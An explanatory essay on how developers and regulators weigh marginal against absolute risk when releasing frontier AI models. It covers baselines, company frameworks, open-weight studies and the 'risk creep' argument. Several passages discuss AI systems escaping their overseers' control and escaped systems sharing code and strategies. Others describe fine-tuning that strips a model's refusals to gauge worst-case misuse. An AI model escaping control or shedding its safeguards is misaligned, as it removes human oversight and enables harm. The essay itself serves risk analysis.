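# Marginal and absolute risk in decisions to release frontier AI models

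## What marginal and absolute risk mean, and what a new model is compared with

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before a company releases one, its staff usually test whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. They then decide whether to release it and with what safeguards, such as refusals, filters, user monitoring and protection of the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it). Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025.

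The case for a release often rests on the claim that the new model gives "no significant uplift over existing models". Uplift means the added ability a model gives someone to carry out a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. The claim is therefore about capability, and means that a person with the new model would get about as far as a person with the older ones. Most readers will instead take it to mean that the release makes harm no more likely. That may well be true, but concluding it requires further assumptions about access, safeguards and users.

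"Existing models" has to mean models that people who might misuse them can get access to. If the only equally capable model is open to a few vetted testers, publicly releasing a new one changes what a terrorist can do, even though the new model is no more capable. Safeguards also affect how much risk a release adds. Two models may be equally capable in virology, but if one refuses virology questions from unvetted users and the other answers them, releasing the second can add substantial risk while releasing the first adds hardly any.

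The number of people who use the model also affects risk. Williams and colleagues point out that harm from bad health advice, or from a chatbot's help with a suicide attempt, is likely to grow with the number of users. The same can hold for deliberate misuse. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 50 people a year attempt some attack and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly probability of at least one success is then about 0.5%. If a release leads another 50 people a year to try, the probability rises to about 1%, even if the model provides no uplift and each person's chance of success stays the same.

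### Absolute risk, marginal risk and why the first is harder to estimate

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. International safety standards define it similarly. The general standard for managing an organisation's risks defines risk more widely, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harms. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the safety definition for frontier AI because the main aim of managing its risks is to protect human life. Under that definition, benefits are left out of the risk estimate and considered later, when someone decides how much risk is acceptable.

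Absolute risk is the total probability and severity of a harm in the world once a model is out. Marginal risk is the difference the model makes:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline

The baseline is the situation one compares the release with. The definition does not specify which situation to use, and most of the difficulty starts with that choice.

The idea is older than AI. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway that follows this rule does not increase its total risk, because a new train usually replaces an old one. The analogy with AI is weaker because a new model mostly adds to those already available. Older models often stay in use, and nobody can recall those whose weights are public.

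Some industries set limits on absolute risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. No one can yet estimate the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack as reliably, for several reasons given by Koessler and colleagues. There are few past incidents to count, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. Many of the events that matter are rare and very severe, and there may be some that nobody has thought of. Researchers understand poorly how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments,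 which have the intelligence on who the malicious actors are and where society is vulnerable.

A comparison avoids part of this problem. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) describes uplift studies, in which researchers give some participants the new model and a control group only existing resources, then compare how well each group completes a task. The researchers don't need to know how many would-be attackers there are, because that number is the same on both sides of the comparison.

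Measuring marginal risk only partly avoids the need to estimate absolute risk, though. If participants in a study succeed twice as often with the model, the result is a ratio. Converting that ratio into a change in the probability of an attack requires knowing how often attackers try and succeed now, which is an absolute figure. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that where AI worsens an existing danger, someone has to estimate the baseline risk before anyone can set a limit on the increase.

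### The possible baselines

Williams and colleagues list several situations with which a developer might compare a new model. The most demanding is usually a world in which the attacker has no AI model. A similar option is the technology of a past year, typically 2023, which gives the comparison a specific date but includes some AI, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A developer can also use its own previous model, which is convenient because its staff have access to both models and know how the old one behaved in use. Or it can use a competitor's model, on the assumption that a person refused by one chatbot will try another. Evaluators sometimes also compare models with human performance on a task, though this is a better way to measure capability than to measure what a release changes.

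Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a fixed point without modern AI systems, for example a world with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it rises whenever anyone releases a more dangerous one. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the policies don't consistently specify which baseline they use. They recommend that developers specify it, partly because each release in a series can look safe against a moving baseline while total risk rises.

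The marginal risk can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly probability of a given attack is 1.0% in a world without AI, 2.8% with today's models, and 3.0% after a new release. The release adds 2.0 percentage points compared with the pre-AI baseline, but only 0.2 points compared with the post-AI baseline. The absolute risk is 3.0% either way. A company that had promised to add no more than one point would break its promise under the pre-AI baseline and keep it under the post-AI baseline.

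Both subtractions are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.2 points are the part the developer controls, because if it withholds the model, the risk stays at 2.8% and does not return to 1.0%. The 2.0 points are the increase from all AI, including this release. No single developer caused all of that increase, but a health ministry planning for attacks would want to know it, along with the 3.0% total. It is a mistake to report the 0.2 points when the question is how much AI as a whole has raised the risk.

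### Setting a limit on the increase

Koessler and colleagues wrote about thresholds, the limits beyond which a developer must add safeguards or hold back. A threshold can be set on the computing power used in training, on a model's capabilities or on risk itself. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only as a first filter. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are unreliable. They advise companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A capability threshold therefore has a baseline built into it, even if no one has written it down.

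For existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think a limit should usually refer to marginal risk. One of their conditions is that the increase be stated in absolute terms, in percentage points or deaths, because a percentage increase doesn't show how large the risk was to begin with. For example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the invented example, the step from 2.8% to 3.0% is a rise of about 7% and the step from 1.0% to 3.0% is a rise of 200%, but neither percentage increase shows how likely the attack is.

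Their other condition is a clear definition of the baseline. The definition would have to settle whether current AI systems count, whether a company's own earlier models count or only those of its competitors, and whether models that competitors have yet to release may count. They are wary of counting unreleased models, since each company might then behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to.

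Koessler and colleagues also note that any numerical limit gives a company that wants to release a model a reason to produce a low risk estimate, and that uncertainty makes a low estimate easier to justify. They suggest using outside assessors, or separate assessors for separate steps of an attack. If the baseline is undefined, a company can also lower its estimate by choosing a different baseline, even when the evidence stays the same.

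### Dangers that AI itself creates

The advice to use marginal risk does not apply to dangers that would not exist without AI. The main example is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The probability of this in a world without AI is zero, so marginal risk measured against a pre-AI baseline equals absolute risk. A developer using that baseline still has to estimate absolute risk, which it had hoped to avoid.

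A post-AI baseline does worse because it can mislead about the risk of losing control of a model. Existing models lower a new model's marginal risk of misuse, since an attacker who already has one capable model gains little from a second. But each model that might escape control adds its own risk. If a competitor's system has a 1% chance of escaping its overseers' control, and a new system has its own independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, even if the two are equally capable. Some of this risk also arises before any release. Meta expects that loss of control could be about as likely with a model that only its own staff use as with one it has released.

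Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists what staff may weigh when they judge whether the remaining risk of a deployment is acceptable. For misuse, the list includes the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. For misalignment, where the worry is that the model itself acts against human control, the model's own propensities replace that item. However, for both kinds of risk, Google may still accept a level of security for the weights because it matches what others apply to similar models.

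### How developers word the comparison

Google and Meta revised their frameworks in April 2026, and Microsoft published a new version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026. Meta's revision replaced its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, which had a much narrower test. Amazon's wording comes from its February 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it.

| Developer | Wording | Baseline |
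|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 | Misuse thresholds: additional harm "relative to a baseline without generative AI". Release decision: also "other publicly available models" | Pre-AI for the threshold, post-AI allowed for the decision |
| Meta, 2025 | What the model would "uniquely enable" | Post-AI in effect |
| Meta, 2026 | Whether the model could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario | Mixed |
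| Microsoft, 2026 | Uplift "over and above currently available tools and information", including open-weight models | Post-AI |
| Amazon, 2025 | "material 'uplift' in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Unclear whether "tools" include AI models |

Google uses a fixed baseline to judge whether a model has reached a misuse threshold, but may use a changing one to decide how to respond. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company's reviewers can take into account that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". In the invented example, the 2.0 points would put the model over the threshold, and the 0.2 points could help to justify its release.

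Meta's old phrase, "uniquely enable", was the most permissive of the set, because once two models can enable the same attack, neither meets the test. The new phrase avoids this problem because Meta defines a substantial contribution as a material factor in an outcome, and two models can both be material factors. "Uniquely enable" remains in one part of the definition of Meta's highest risk level. Meta also still uses two baselines. It includes a catastrophic outcome in its framework only if nobody could currently cause it without general-purpose AI, which is a pre-AI baseline. But the control group in its uplift studies has "existing AI models" along with textbooks and the internet, so those studies measure uplift over the models available at the time.

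Microsoft makes this comparison earlier than Google does. Its assessors consider uplift over current tools, among other things, when they rate a model's capability as low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating triggers further review and stronger safeguards. A model could in principle get a lower rating because open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download, run and modify) had caught up with it. Microsoft's thresholds themselves refer to "meaningful uplift" for a person of a given skill level but don't specify a baseline.

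Anthropic, by contrast, uses a fixed baseline for one of its thresholds. A footnote to its July 2026 policy measures that threshold against the best models of 2023, so GPT-4 and its contemporaries are part of the baseline, and competitors' later releases don't change it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also had clauses that take account of competitors with weaker safeguards.

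## The case for marginal risk in decisions to release model weights

The argument for judging releases by marginal risk matters most for open-weight models, because their developers give up most ways of limiting harm after release. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't see how they use the model, block them or take it back, and users can remove the model's refusals with some further training. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that anyone assessing such a model should ask how much misuse it adds beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow.

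### How the argument runs

The case for marginal risk starts from the idea that a decision should be judged by what it changes. If a developer withholds a model and would-be attackers use another that works just as well, the public is no safer.

It follows that harm people would have done with existing tools should not count against the release. For example, when researchers showed that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was on the internet. They cited two studies from early 2024 that found language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet.

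This step is easy to overstate, because a harm can be possible with old tools and still become much more common with a new one. People could fake sexual images in Photoshop long before generative AI, but it took some skill. The reasoning therefore applies only to harm that would have happened anyway. To estimate the amount of such harm, we need evidence about what an attack costs, how much skill it takes and how many people would try.

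Withholding a model's weights also means losing the benefits of release. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to another company. Researchers can study the model's internals and repeat an experiment years later, which they can't do once a company has retired a closed model. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July 2026 letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes a serious cyberattack that users of a closed model launched unintentionally. The guardrails on other closed models kept them from helping the defenders, who eventually got help from an open-weight model. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that weights without the training data aren't enough for some kinds of research, and that open models do little about the concentrated market for AI chips.

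Defenders of open weights conclude that whoever wants to restrict a release should first show that it adds harm. The earlier steps in their argument only support weighing the added harm against the lost benefits, and don't settle who has the burden of proof when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier analyses of misuse and judged six incomplete. They added that this did not make those analyses wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. An advocate of openness can treat that gap as permission to release, while a cautious regulator can treat it as a reason to wait. One consideration in the regulator's favour is that a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't recall published ones.

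### The six steps and two contrasting cases

Kapoor and colleagues based their method on threat modelling in computer security. An assessor first names the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad a category, since writing malware and finding software flaws need separate analyses. The assessor then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place, such as spam filters and criminal law.

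The assessor then looks for evidence of marginal risk. For instance, a phishing email written by a model adds little marginal risk if filters catch it as reliably as one written by a person. The assessor can also compare releasing the weights with hosting the same model, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, because its safeguards can fail too. The last two steps are to judge how easily defences could adapt and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the result.

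They applied the method to two cases and got different answers.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Digitally altered intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers find flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups make sexual images of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long used automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images of women |
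| Existing defences | Layered security, patching, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts can make images of specific people; several documented incidents |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | The models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible |
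| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools and use them; the balance with attackers does not shift dramatically | People will go on misusing models that are already out |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Both harms existed before generative AI, so the later steps separated the cases. A software company can use a model to find and fix its own flaws, whereas a person in a faked image gains nothing from having the image generator. Keeping models closed would also do more to prevent faked sexual images than software attacks, because a company hosting a model can block sexual images of real people but can't easily tell whether someone searching for a software flaw means to fix it or exploit it.

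The low rating for software flaws applies to the models of early 2024. It assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would hold, and it relied on the absence of known attacks. Neither basis may safely be carried over to 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance.

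Kapoor and colleagues also say that their method is not a complete rule for release decisions. It has no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, and it leaves out the downsides of withholding a model. It also can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. A finding of low marginal risk therefore removes one objection to a release but doesn't settle whether the release is a good idea.

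### What the US government took from the approach

The US government took up this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, wrote the report in response to an executive order by President Biden. NTIA received 332 public comments and found that commenters generally agreed with basing the analysis on marginal risk. The report cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues and extended the idea to marginal benefits.

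The background chapter of NTIA's report sets three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. The risk must be greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and from technology other than AI, and greater than the risk from open-weight models that are already out. The last condition raises the baseline with every open release. NTIA's reason for it was that a restriction works best on weights that nobody has published yet, because published weights are hard to "un-release."

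NTIA cautioned that considering marginal risk does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems already exist, and that the risks of both open and closed models need managing.

NTIA's report concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government gather and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access. NTIA wanted officials to track, among other things, how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

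NTIA acknowledged a timing problem in this plan. Most research on what models can do uses models that have already been released, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as writing that even with perfect forecasts of performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

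### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to produce such evidence before it released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. Because an attacker can retrain the model, testing it as released would have revealed little about this, so they trained modified versions to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

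The biology evaluations compared the modified model with o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable closed models, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Some figures for human experts come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
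|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of a biological attack | Above the approximate expert score (20%) | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | Above a strong PhD scientist (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Below the median expert (42%) | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
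| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Below a strong expert (36.4%) | Below | Above all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four further tests. On average the modified model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues gave it extra training but did nothing equivalent for the others, and so underestimated the others' worst-case abilities. But their training data was limited and their tools were basic, so a determined attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Some of the results have margins of error several points wide. The test scores also leave out factors that could matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to retrain or how often it makes things up.

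The cybersecurity tests used hacking competition problems and five simulated networks. The modified model scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional-level problems, with 12 attempts allowed at each. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate. None of the models they tested could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks unaided. However, they used o3 as the only outside comparison and didn't test other open-weight models, so the finding that gpt-oss added little to what was already downloadable applies only to biology.

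### Two reasons for the release

OpenAI drew two separate conclusions from this work. The first was that gpt-oss stayed below the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. Since the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it was below High too. This reasoning doesn't depend on what other open models can do, but if OpenAI had underestimated o3, it would have underestimated gpt-oss as well.

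The other conclusion was that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the biological capabilities available in open-weight models. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well. That could be true even if all of these models were above the High threshold, and a model below the threshold could still be far ahead of every other open model. Both conclusions favoured releasing gpt-oss, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

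The conclusion about open models also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. OpenAI initially used DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main comparison, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the assessment, and OpenAI found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. The estimated marginal risk fell because two other developers had published their weights, even though gpt-oss was no safer.

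Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release, alongside OpenAI's wider review of threats and safeguards. METR (2025) reviewed the testing method but did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Wallace and colleagues also warn that developers of open models should consider absolute risk, since a series of releases could raise risk to dangerous levels even if each one adds only a little.

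### Whether a comparison on release day lasts

A test before release measures what people can do with a model using the tools available at the time. Wallace and colleagues name several changes that might have raised their scores, including software that helps a model keep track of a long task and training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Anyone with the weights can make such changes later, so the model can become more dangerous after release, and the developer cannot respond by restricting access.

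This weakens some comparisons more than others. If new tools improve all open models equally, a given release still adds little risk, although the total risk has gone up. If the tools suit one model better, that model's marginal risk grows. Comparisons with closed models are less stable, because a company can retire a closed model or strengthen its safeguards, and the open model then adds more risk than it did on release day. Marginal risk can also fall, because newer open models usually overtake an old one, which then adds very little.

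Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company assessed its Inkling models, the first of which it released on July 15, 2026. The main question was again whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open models. The company considered it "important but not sufficient" that a model did not advance dangerous capabilities. It also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or how easily it could be customised, would make the same capabilities easier to use. After internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a study of worst-case retraining, the company concluded that material added risk was unlikely. Like gpt-oss, Inkling was a fairly easy case, because the company did not consider it one of the most capable models available.

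For more powerful models, Thinking Machines Lab proposes to widen access in stages, starting with options such as monitored access through its own servers. This delays the irreversible step of releasing the weights until there is more evidence. It also gives defenders time, so a model that is too risky to release now may become acceptable later. However, some users have to wait, and even limited access helps some attackers.

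The value of such a delay became a practical question in 2026. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview closed in April. By June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that freely available models had already caught up with it in hacking ability. If so, withholding the model's weights gave defenders only a few months.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and has long defended open models, argued in the autumn that even those months had not mattered much. By his account, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, had reached the level of Mythos, yet he saw little public evidence of change more than a month after its weights came out. He concluded that releasing Mythos's weights in April would have been more or less fine, and would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

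A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", then followed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, still largely defends his argument but is "nervous about it", and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software. He also gives more credit to the safety researchers who had described a new era of instability without predicting disaster. He distinguishes finding a flaw from doing harm. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users who visited it, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit.

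Neither the quiet month nor the wave of disclosures shows how much risk open weights added. A month is a short time for attackers to find flaws, exploit them and be discovered. The number of disclosures doesn't show whether open or closed models found the flaws, and people can fix a flaw once it is known. The episode does cast doubt on the assumption behind the low rating in 2024, that defenders would stay comfortably ahead of attackers.

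*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written in November for Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, accepts that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow. It proposes a new evaluation of the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training, architecture, ability to use tools or act as an agent, or form of release. This rule would cover a new version, or a move from hosted access to public weights, but it may not cover a tool that an outsider builds for weights published a year earlier.

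Even if a new evaluation found that a released model had become unacceptably dangerous, the developer could not withdraw it. The developer could look for modified copies on public platforms, share warnings, and rely on those platforms and on defenders to limit the damage. Tse and colleagues therefore want more caution before release. They recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model. They also favour release in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, which it gave first to selected security partners for testing and then to a wider group, before publishing the weights.

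## Whether small accepted increases add up to unacceptable risk

Because nobody can withdraw published weights, every open release becomes a permanent part of the baseline for the next one. A hosted model belongs to the baseline too, for as long as people can use it. This is the starting point of the accumulation argument, the objection that releases which each add little risk can together raise absolute risk to a level nobody would have accepted in one step. The argument has four premises:

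1. Developers compare each new model with the models already available.
2. They accept a release if it adds no more than some small amount of risk.
3. After its release, the model counts as available.
4. No rule limits the sum of the increases.

If all of these conditions hold, total risk can keep rising while every release passes. In the earlier invented example, the yearly probability of an attack was 1.0% without AI and 3.0% after the latest release. If ten releases each added 0.2 percentage points to produce this rise, and developers accept any increase below 0.5 points, every release would have passed.

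| Release | Probability afterwards | Added by this release | Added since the pre-AI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 5th | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 6th | 2.2% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 10th | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

All ten releases pass if each is judged only on the risk it adds. A cap on total risk of one point above the pre-AI level would stop the sixth release, although that release adds no more risk than any of the five before it.

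This arithmetic shows that the rule permits a large rise, but not that one will happen. If each release added half as much as the one before, starting from 0.2 points, the total would never rise by more than 0.4 points. Better defences could also bring the total down between releases.

The rule also limits how much risk each release can add, but not how often developers can release models. A company whose planned model would add a full point could instead release five versions that add 0.2 points each, for the same total increase. A monthly limit on the increase would prevent this, but only if all companies shared it. Ten companies that each added 0.1 points a month would use up the one-point cap in the first month.

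People who broadly accept the marginal risk approach have raised the same problem. Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises it about a shift by developers towards post-AI baselines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep". The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies' own industry body acknowledges the weakness. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company reasonably judges its own contribution to be small and nobody notices the rise in overall risk.

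### Small steps in actual releases

In an August 2025 newsletter post, *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz applied the argument to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI had found that existing open models came close to the modified gpt-oss on most biology tests, but Mowshowitz thought one set of results showed a potentially substantial jump. In his view, OpenAI had made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model and released it because the improvement was too small to matter, and "that process can then repeat."

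He still found it reasonable to say that matching a danger someone else has already created doesn't make things much worse. He added that if other open developers were going to publish anyway, the small difference wouldn't set off further releases. His main objection was that Chinese developers could train their own models on the outputs of gpt-oss and catch up faster. The release would then also raise the baseline through the models others built with its help, an effect that testing gpt-oss alone can't measure.

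The same post quotes David Manheim, who thought gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful than unmonitored models from other providers, "which can already enable bioterrorism". If he was right about those models, gpt-oss added little risk partly because the risk was already too high.

Studies can also fail to detect small increases. In *Gemini 3* (November 2025), Mowshowitz discussed a Google experiment on manipulation in which 610 participants either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards with common arguments. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both differed significantly from the flashcards on most measures, but not from each other, and that the results were not near its alert thresholds. Mowshowitz replied that if differences as large as those in the published results weren't significant, the study had too few participants to rely on. He also thought significance tests were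 the wrong tool for marginal improvements.

Increases in risk that are each too small for a study to detect can add up to a large one. Suppose one model changes the minds of 20% of the people it talks to, and its successor 24%. A study with 300 people per model would miss that difference about four times in five. After five increases of four percentage points, the figure would be 40%, and a study of the same size comparing the newest model with the oldest would almost certainly detect the change.

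Another difficulty is deciding when a capability counts as already available. In early 2026 Google released a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses much more computing power per question, and at first published no safety results for it. Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that anyone willing to build a system that used still more computing power could already go far beyond it. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, answered that much of the cost lies in working out how to spend the money well, so a ready-made product gives attackers a substantial jump in practice. He wrote that when he believed Deep Think was only better software around an older model, and later learned that it ran on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, but his point applies to any release that makes an existing ability easier to use. If the baseline includes everything an expert team could build, the assessment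 will miss what the release adds for everyone else.

Anthropic's Claude Opus releases give outsiders an example of models being compared with their predecessors. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (April 2026) summarised the release decision as a finding that Opus 4.7 was not substantially different from Opus 4.6 on the key risks. The two models scored about the same on most cybersecurity tests, but in a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, partial successes rose from 22.8% to 45.2%, while full successes rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Mowshowitz accepted that Opus 4.7 did not advance the frontier if Claude Mythos Preview, which fully succeeded 72% of the time, was included. But Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, so most attackers could not have used it instead.

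In the system card (the report that accompanies a release) for its next model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, and about equally capable with safeguards on. It again concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic then described Opus 5 as "substantially stronger than Claude Opus 4.8 across the board".

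The Opus series only partly supports the accumulation argument. Anthropic openly described the last step as large, and it judged the catastrophic risk from deploying Opus 4.8 to be low in absolute terms. Better safeguards can keep risk steady while capability grows. Still, someone who reads only that each model resembles the one before has to add up the differences to see how much the models have changed across the series.

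A single release can also move the baseline a long way. Suppose a developer's model scores 30% on a hacking test. The developer then releases an open successor, which scores 80% instead of 90% because cyberattack material was removed from its training data. If another developer then releases an open model that scores 82%, it will be only two points above the successor but 52 points above the original model. Comparing it only with the newest models would miss most of the increase in capability, although a test score is not a probability of harm.

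### Whether a second risky model adds anything

The accumulation argument holds only if each release adds some risk. If a new model only matches one that is already out, its developer can reply that it adds no risk, and that ten such models would add none either. Williams and colleagues examined when this is true for misuse. They wrote about companies that weaken their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, but the same conditions matter for the release of a new model.

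Attackers must be aware that the existing model can help them. Information about its dangerous abilities may not be public, and an attacker may use a famous chatbot instead of a more dangerous but lesser-known model. Switching to it must also be easy. It often is, but moving from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model can require hardware and technical skill. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable.

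Attackers would probably gain something from using two models together. Models have different strengths, so one might be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code for it. Two models with similar average scores can then enable more harm together than either could alone. Testing each model separately would miss this.

Accidents differ from deliberate misuse because the person harmed is often the user. An attacker can pick the most useful model, but a user who gets dangerous health advice usually wasn't looking for the riskiest one, and the existence of a worse chatbot elsewhere doesn't protect them. Total harm stays the same only if the new model's users would otherwise have used an equally risky one.

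A second, independent system nearly doubles the risk of losing control, as in the earlier example of two 1% chances. For the same reason, a laboratory that might release a pandemic virus could not excuse its carelessness by pointing to another laboratory that was just as careless. Williams and colleagues add that AI systems that escaped control could exchange code and strategies, or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, so two escapes might be more than twice as bad as one.

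Biosecurity researchers also sometimes consider marginal risk. If several laboratories already study a virus, people may consider the risk added by one more relatively low. However, those laboratories work under strict regulation, unlike most AI developers.

### When one more developer makes little difference

Defenders of marginal risk can answer that a catastrophe may be overdetermined, meaning that it would probably happen even if one contributor stopped. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first to build one determines the outcome, and has only a 10% chance of having made the system safe enough.

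If three developers each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Multiplying by the 90% chance that the system is unsafe gives a total risk of 89.28%. With two developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and the total risk is 86.4%, so the third developer adds 2.88 percentage points. A single developer would create a risk of 72%.

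The third developer adds so little risk because the other two have already made catastrophe very likely. When the individual risks are small, the total is close to their sum. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would add 0.98 percentage points, bringing the total to 2.97%.

The example also assumes that the developers' chances of success are independent, but they use similar methods, so if one can build such a system, the others probably can too. This correlation makes the third developer matter even less. Competition has the opposite effect. If a third developer made everyone hurry, and the chance of a safe system fell from 10% to 5%, the third developer would add 7.84 points, bringing the total to 94.24%.

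The more serious difficulty is coordination. Each of the three developers in the original example can truthfully say that quitting alone would reduce the risk by only 2.88 points. These reductions add up to 8.64 points, but if all three quit, the risk falls by 89.28 points. Marginal risk is the right figure for a developer who has to take the others' conduct as given, but not for deciding whether the three should agree to stop, because the individual figures leave out most of the risk they could remove together.

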